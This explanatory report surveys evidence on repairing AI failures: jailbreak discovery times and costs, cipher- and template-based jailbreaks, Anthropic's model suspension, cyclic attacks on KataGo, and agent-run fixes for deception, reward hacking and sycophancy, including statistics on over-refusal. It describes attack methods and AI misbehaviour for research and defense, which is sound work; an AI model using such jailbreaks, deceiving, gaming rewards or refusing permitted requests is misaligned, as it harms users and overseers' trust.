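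More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from an AISI contest, a model's score on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI attributes differences in robustness mainly to how much work developers put into their defenses. A more capable model can be easier to attack if it can process a language or code that its filter can't.

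More recently, AISI tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would help with cyberattacks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious cyber request in OpenAI's set, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented AISI from checking the final result. The time isn't directly comparable to the seven hours spent on biological misuse, but both efforts took about a day or less.

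Money is another way to measure effort. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and combined them automatically. It ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 designed with expert guidance against each of four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Random combinations alone produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini.

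The same search found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for which FAR.AI puts the cost above $14,200. A search of this size can miss rare weaknesses. If one combination in 1,000 worked, 1,500 random tries would all fail about 22% of the time. The search also used only known techniques, which developers can train their filters to catch. FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum and notes that people refused by one model can move to another.

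### Why rising effort is not convergence

The time to the first break measures how hard it is to find one weakness. Repeatedly fixing weaknesses eventually makes a system safe only if they run out or become too rare for any realistic attacker to find.

Suppose a developer repairs its system after every break and gives each new version to the same team of experts. If the breaks take 7, 14, 28 and 56 hours, the weaknesses are getting scarcer. If they take 7, 9, 6 and 8 hours, each repair removes one weakness but leaves many others, and the team can still break in within a day. Either history could start with a jump from 10 minutes to 7 hours when the developer installs its first serious filter. AISI's comparison has only two points, from two different systems, so it fits either history.

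The human hours needed to break a system can also fall without any change in its defenses. The experts who broke Anthropic's filters outside the bounty used automated tools, and *Claudini* reported that AI agents can devise new attack methods. If better tools make an expert ten times as fast, a break that used to take 70 hours takes 7. To learn whether its defenses have improved, a developer would have to retest the old version with the new tools.

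A universal jailbreak that takes 7 hours to develop can take seconds to copy, so the amount of misuse depends more on how quickly the developer notices and blocks the attack than on how long it took to find.

Making attacks take more effort is useful even if weaknesses never run out, because it excludes people without the skill or patience to find one. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between the discovery that AI systems have a dangerous ability and the time when malicious users can easily get it. Governments and companies can use this period to strengthen other protections, such as security software. But the cost of building a model with a given ability has fallen quickly, so somebody will eventually be able to build an unguarded one cheaply.

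### How developers report their repair cycles

Developers describe their tests and safeguards in documents called system cards. For its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI reports running an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used computing equivalent to over 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single Nvidia A100 chip. The card for the models' preview release says that OpenAI's staff reproduce each newly reported jailbreak, change the safeguards, and test again, while automated attacks continue during deployment.

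Computing time measures how much effort a developer put into searching for attacks, but not how effective the search was. For example, the automated search in the adaptive test of PromptArmor probably learned very little from its attempts.

In the GPT-6 Astra model card, OpenAI describes this later model as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and on jailbreak testing by staff and outsiders. This comparison gives the direction of the change, but to judge its size, a reader would also need the attackers' success rate, their budget and what they knew about the defenses. Cunningham and colleagues came closer to this by publishing counts, which made it possible to see how uncertain their improvement was.

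### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a single reported bypass led Anthropic to withdraw a model for all its users. The company had released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 with strong filters against use in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyberdefense.

On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details, but the company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

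Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) identifies the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same code. It concluded that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, and other researchers could test most of them.

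Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier with the government's help. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but this figure comes from a static test, since it covers one known technique. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted its order on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

Anthropic's filters block some requests that are probably harmless, an approach it calls a "safety margin". Suppose a filter scores requests for danger from 0 to 100, and real harm starts at 70. If the filter blocks everything from 70 up, an attacker who can disguise requests to score 20 points lower can get past it with a request whose true danger is 75. If the filter blocks everything from 40 up, that disguised request scores 55 and the filter still stops it. The attacker can then get past it only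 with requests whose true danger is below 60, which do no real harm. But the lower threshold also blocks other users' harmless requests that score between 40 and 70.

Under this design, the number of jailbreaks is a poor measure of danger, because many of them give access only to tasks inside the margin. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. The scale might help governments decide when a jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model.

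### Ten months of jailbreak attempts

Contests and expert tests show what people can do when asked to attack a model. Chatbot logs contain attempts by ordinary users, which change over time. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) collects dated prompts from a ten-month period, both harmless ones and jailbreaks, and tests ways to keep a jailbreak detector up to date.

One method needs people to label prompts only for the first month. After that, the detector labels new prompts itself and retrains on its own labels. This detector did as well as one trained on human labels for the whole period.

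This is surprising, because a detector that trains on its own labels can reinforce its own mistakes. If it misses a jailbreak, the prompt enters the next training set labeled as harmless. The method can still work if jailbreaks change gradually. Suppose the detector can catch jailbreak A, and users develop B, which resembles A, and later C, which resembles B but not A. The detector catches B, retrains on it, and can then catch C. If C had appeared first, the detector would have missed it and been trained to treat it as harmless.

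The other method looks for jailbreaks that don't resemble earlier ones. Many jailbreaks consist of a reusable template with a harmful request placed inside it. The system separates the two and tests whether the template gets harmful answers from a model, so it can catch templates with unfamiliar wording.

The researchers applied both detectors to past conversations, so the people who wrote the prompts weren't responding to either one. In the terms of performative prediction, the shift was exogenous to the detectors. The results suggest that retraining can keep up with the ordinary evolution of jailbreaks, but they don't show that it would keep up with users trying to get past that particular detector, as spammers did with Hotmail's filters.

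### Authors who write with chatbots

Chatbots also change the writing of people who aren't trying to attack them. After ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022, certain words became more or less common in academic papers, and researchers found that these changes were strongly correlated with chatbot use. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) tracks such words in the abstracts of papers on arXiv, a site where researchers share their work. "Significant" and "additionally" kept becoming more common, while "is" and "are" kept becoming rarer.

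Readers came to see other words, such as "delve" and "intricate", as signs of ChatGPT. Authors who know this have a reason to delete them, just as spammers have a reason to drop words that filters look for. But *Beyond Via* (2026) finds that newer chatbots no longer use these two words. If "delve" becomes rarer in abstracts, authors may be hiding a chatbot's help or simply using a newer chatbot.

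The same problem arises with the word "furthermore", whose frequency rose sharply and then fell back close to its earlier trend. All the models in the study except GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, strongly favored the word, so the fall may mean more authors had begun to use GPT-5 Nano or a similar model.

These changes make it harder to measure how many authors use chatbots. Someone who counted only "delve" could conclude that chatbot use was falling while it was rising. *Human-LLM Coevolution* adds that chatbots are probably changing how their users write, so authors may use words they picked up from a chatbot even when writing without one. A detector that relied on such words would then flag text that people had written entirely themselves.

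Comparing well-known marker words with obscure ones would help to show whether authors are avoiding the words or chatbots are using them less, because authors can deliberately avoid only the markers they know about. Suppose newer chatbots use both a famous marker and an obscure one half as often as older chatbots did. If both words became rarer in abstracts by the same proportion, the newer chatbots could explain the whole change. If the famous word declined more, or began to decline before the newer chatbots came out, some authors were probably removing it by hand.

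## Experiments that repair one failure and look for the next

In a repair experiment, researchers control the system, so they can isolate the effect of a single repair. This is rarely possible with logs and contests, where the models, the users and the attackers' tools all change at the same time. One of the most thorough repair experiments used programs that play the board game Go.

### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

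In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program when the experiments began, learned mainly by playing against itself. It picks each move using a neural network and a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in "visits", and KataGo is superhuman at about 64 visits per move.

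*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker program trained only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 72% when KataGo used ten million. In its "cyclic" attack, the attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved. The attacker still loses to amateurs. One of the researchers learned to win with the same attack by hand.

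A person can defend easily by capturing the small group inside the ring first. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) considered Go a favorable place to test repairs because KataGo already played far better than people, its opponents could make only a limited set of moves, and the weakness was simple enough to explain to a beginner. They trained new attackers against each of three defenses. The attackers could query the defended network on any position but couldn't see its parameters.

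### Three defenses and their new attackers

KataGo's developer had already introduced one defense in December 2022, starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions that contained such rings. The original attacker stopped winning. By the end of 2023, the program had trained this way for a year.

For another defense, Tseng's team ran nine rounds of attack and repair:

1. Train KataGo on a mixture of games, 18% of them against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its results against that attacker stop improving.
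2. Freeze KataGo and train the attacker until it wins most games again or uses up its computing budget.
3. Return to step 1.

The remaining defense replaced KataGo's convolutional neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods. The developer had suggested that such a network might learn to judge groups by a local rule that fails on large rings. Tseng's team trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

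The table shows how attackers did against each defended program. The computing figures include the training of the network that each attacker started from.

| Defended program | Attacker | Visits per move by the defended program | Games the attacker won | Attacker's training computation, as a share of the defended program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
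| Ring positions, December 2023 | New cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attacker | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| More positions, May 2024 | Another cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | Attacker from the last round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | New cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

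In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then needs to recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids it. This attack doesn't use a ring. The developer found that older versions of KataGo misjudged the same positions, so the repair had not created the weakness.

In February 2024 he added positions from the gift attack and the new cyclic attack to the practice games. By May the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng's team then trained another cyclic attacker, which favored a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of its games. Training it took 293 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor, less than 1% of the computation used to train the KataGo version it beat.

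The transformer also lost to cyclic attacks, so convolutional networks aren't the only cause, if they are a cause at all. Its attacker's training, at 467% of the transformer's own, looks high because the transformer had little training. Adapting an existing attacker took extra training equal to about 73% of the transformer's. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions that expose its mistakes.

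### What nine rounds changed

After the nine rounds, KataGo could beat every attacker it had trained against. The separately trained attacker's win rate also fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo used 4,096 visits. The attacker from the last round still won 42% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The repairs made some attacks less effective, but the attacker could still find new versions of the ring.

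These versions look almost alike to a person. The attackers varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the small group inside it, and the same simple defense works against them all. KataGo learned to handle the versions it had trained on without learning the general rule.

The attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did badly against the versions of KataGo they were trained to beat, but the attacker from round 9 also beat those versions, even at high visit counts. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers did badly because they had got stuck, not because KataGo had become hard to attack.

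KataGo lost some strength in ordinary play over the nine rounds. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended 2022 version won 66% of its games against the final version. The team had accepted this risk by using far more games against attackers than KataGo's developer did.

More rounds might work better, but in this experiment training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding ways to generate varied attacks with less computation, or updating the defended program while the attacker is still learning. They also cite a concurrent study of a network that combines convolution with a transformer. This network resisted a set of positions from the original cyclic attack better than a similar convolutional network, but it was still vulnerable. Testing on fixed positions also doesn't measure how well the network would resist a new attacker.

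### Removing one misleading cue

Image classifiers can fail even when no one is attacking them, because they learn shortcuts, features that predict the right answer in the training data but have little to do with the task. Suppose most cow photographs in a training set show grass, and many also carry a farming magazine's watermark. A classifier may learn to use both. If the developer adds pictures of cows on beaches, grass becomes less useful, and the classifier may rely more on the watermark.

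The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that Li and colleagues found that reducing a model's dependence on one shortcut increased its dependence on others. Training can reduce errors by using any cue that still works. A developer who tested only images of cows without grass would see an improvement and miss the new errors on cows without watermarks. Testing each cue separately would reveal these errors, but only for cues the developer knows about. The survey describes unknown shortcuts as a harder problem that future research needs to address.

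### Blocking a class of jailbreaks from one example

In Go, the defenders trained on many examples of each attack. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a developer could stop a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only one. They used six known jailbreak strategies and three chat models, each with a filter that read users' messages. Their best method works as follows:

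1. Find one successful jailbreak for each strategy.
2. Ask a language model to write similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests, with up to 1,000 attempts per strategy.
3. Train the filter on all of these, together with harmless messages.

The retrained filter cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% on variants it hadn't seen. For example, the filter trained on harmful requests written in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, or in numerical character codes, and was then tested on requests in Morse code. Much of this improvement came from the extra examples. When the filter trained only on the observed jailbreaks, attacks of both sorts succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% when it also trained on the extra examples.

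Another method, in which a language model wrote text patterns to block, also did well on attacks of the same kinds. It cut their success more than fifteenfold after one example, but it lost much more of its effect on the variants. A pattern can match an attack's wording without covering its method.

The retrained filter refused only slightly more harmless messages, so it hadn't simply become stricter. But the researchers drew the harmless messages for both training and testing from the same collection, WildChat. They acknowledge that the filter may partly have learned to recognize messages from that collection, in which case it would refuse more harmless messages elsewhere than it did in the test.

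The unseen variants stand in for attackers who modify a blocked jailbreak, but they came from a fixed set. Nobody searched for ways past the retrained filter, so the results don't show how attackers would adapt to it. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know the method might design jailbreaks to evade it. Their approach also assumes that a developer notices the first successful jailbreak, so it suits misuse that takes many conversations and is a poor defense if a single answer could cause great harm.

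### Ten faults repaired by AI agents

The broadest evidence that repairs can hold comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers used AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to repair ten faults in small open models, including deception, jailbreaks, prompt injection and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). The agents proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and used the scores to decide what to try next.

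Each fault had three to five benchmarks. The score for a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a model resisted 60% of attacks before training and 80% afterward, the method closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method couldn't score well by fixing one and ignoring the others.

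Scores rose for all ten faults. The top method for each fault also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and most of the gains carried over to larger models. But the repairs were partial, with the best method closing 82% of the gap for deception and only 26% for sycophancy. The team also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test while a judge model rates the tested model's worst behavior from 1 (best) to 10. The score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, but the score for deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7.

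A model trained only to resist false claims may learn to contradict everyone. The winning method for countering deception avoided this by using pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to accept the true statement and correct the false one, so contradicting every statement wouldn't have worked.

Using several benchmarks also mattered. When agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of its gap. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where it made the model worse. In the jailbreak experiments, three teams of agents each improved the one benchmark they worked on, but on other jailbreak benchmarks their winning methods were no better on average than the untrained model.

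None of these tests trained an attacker against a repaired model. The Petri auditor came closest, because it made up new scenarios and could respond to the model's answers for up to five turns. But unlike the Go attackers, which improved over thousands of games, it didn't learn from one conversation to the next. The title of a blog post about the same study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, therefore overstates what the tests could establish.

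### Side effects and over-refusal

According to Anthropic's summary, the ten repairs worked "without degrading capabilities". Chen and colleagues checked this with tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following, and rejected any method whose score fell clearly below the untrained model's. But the tests were small, and a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 percentage points to count.

Instruction-following scores fell in all ten repaired models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop is within the margin of error, but chance alone is unlikely to explain all ten, even though some of the repairs shared a starting model. The model repaired for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants, also scored 10 points lower on arithmetic.

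The main runs also measured only one fault at a time, so a repair for sycophancy could have made deception worse without anyone noticing. To check, the team ran two week-long experiments on larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and scored ten kinds of unsafe behavior together. Repairing one kind of failure rarely made another worse. On the 32-billion-parameter model, 116 of 340 attempts improved all ten, and only two made any of them significantly worse.

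The models now failed on harmless requests instead, by refusing them. Refusing more is the easiest way to look safe, and researchers call the excess over-refusal. The team rejected 73 attempts on the 32-billion-parameter model, 69 of them at least partly for over-refusal. The table compares the best attempt that passed every check with the highest-scoring one, which failed for over-refusal. The first five rows give the share of the possible improvement that each attempt achieved.

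| Measure | Best attempt that passed | Highest-scoring attempt, rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Help with harmful tasks | 9.4% | 43.2% |
| Deception | 22.9% | 48.6% |
| Sycophancy or delusion | 16.7% | 64.5% |
| Harassment or hate | 32.5% | 88.3% |
| Child safety | 37.8% | 30.9% |
| Over-refusal, from 1 (none) to 10 | 1.047 | 1.871 |

The untrained model scored 1.011 for over-refusal, so even the attempt that passed probably refused slightly more than the untrained model did. An AI judge rated over-refusal on the same adversarial conversations used for the safety scores, so the ratings are better evidence of the direction of the change than of how often an ordinary user would get an unnecessary refusal.

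The single-benchmark experiments measured refusals more directly. On the jailbreak benchmark StrongREJECT, methods that the team rejected for over-refusal closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for those it accepted. One rejected method produced a model that complied with only 6% of harmless requests. Choosing repairs by jailbreak score alone would have favored some of the least useful models.

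Penalizing the visible signs of a fault can hide the fault without removing it, because a model scores equally well whether the fault is hidden or gone.

### What separated the repairs that held

The experiments differ in how much each repair covered, whether an opponent could search again, and where else the researchers looked for failures:

| Repair | What it covered | Did an opponent search again? | Where else researchers looked | Result |
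|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, ring positions | Known positions | Yes | Other kinds of attack | Old attacks stopped, new ones won |
| Go, nine rounds | Each round's attacker | Yes | Ordinary playing strength | New attackers won, and ordinary play got worse |
| Go, new type of network | A suspected cause, wrongly | Yes | Original attack | The same weakness remained |
| Jailbreak filter | Many variations on one example | No | Unseen variants, harmless messages | Held on the fixed tests |
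| Prompt injection and jailbreaks, one benchmark at a time | That benchmark | No | Other benchmarks, harmless requests | Did not carry over |
| Ten faults, several benchmarks | Several forms of the same fault | No | Unseen benchmark, new scenarios, capabilities | Held, with some loss of instruction-following |

Repairs that covered more forms of a failure generalized better. Peng's filter improved with more generated examples, and Chen's methods carried over when the agents worked on several benchmarks. These results don't show that a repair removed the cause of a failure. In Go, the one repair aimed at a suspected cause failed because the guess was wrong. Chen's trained models show the fault less often, but nobody has shown that they lack whatever produced it.

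Only the Go defenses faced attackers trained after the repair, so the better results elsewhere may partly reflect easier tests. KataGo's second set of practice positions cut the previous cyclic attacker's win rate about twentyfold, similar to the more than fifteenfold cut from Peng's filter on unseen variants. The Go repair would also have looked successful if Tseng's team had stopped there, but a new attacker won three games out of four.

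New attacks don't always defeat a repair. Adversarial training on images kept most of its measured accuracy when researchers attacked it again. Both it and the nine rounds in Go generate fresh attacks during training, and one likely reason their results differ is the amount of computing each attack needs. An attack on an image takes a few steps of calculation, so training can include millions of them. A Go attacker took hundreds of days of computing, and KataGo trained against only nine before the final test. Language models may fall between the two, because automated attacks on them are slower than attacks on images but need much less computing than training a Go program.

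Researchers also detected the repairs' side effects only where they measured them. Tseng's team matched the hardened KataGo against its predecessor, and Chen's team counted refusals. Chen and colleagues note that their methods may harm abilities they didn't test, and that they didn't check whether the gains last when a model trains extensively on other tasks. They published their code and benchmarks, and the small models are open, so other researchers could train attackers against the repaired versions, as Tseng's team did in Go.
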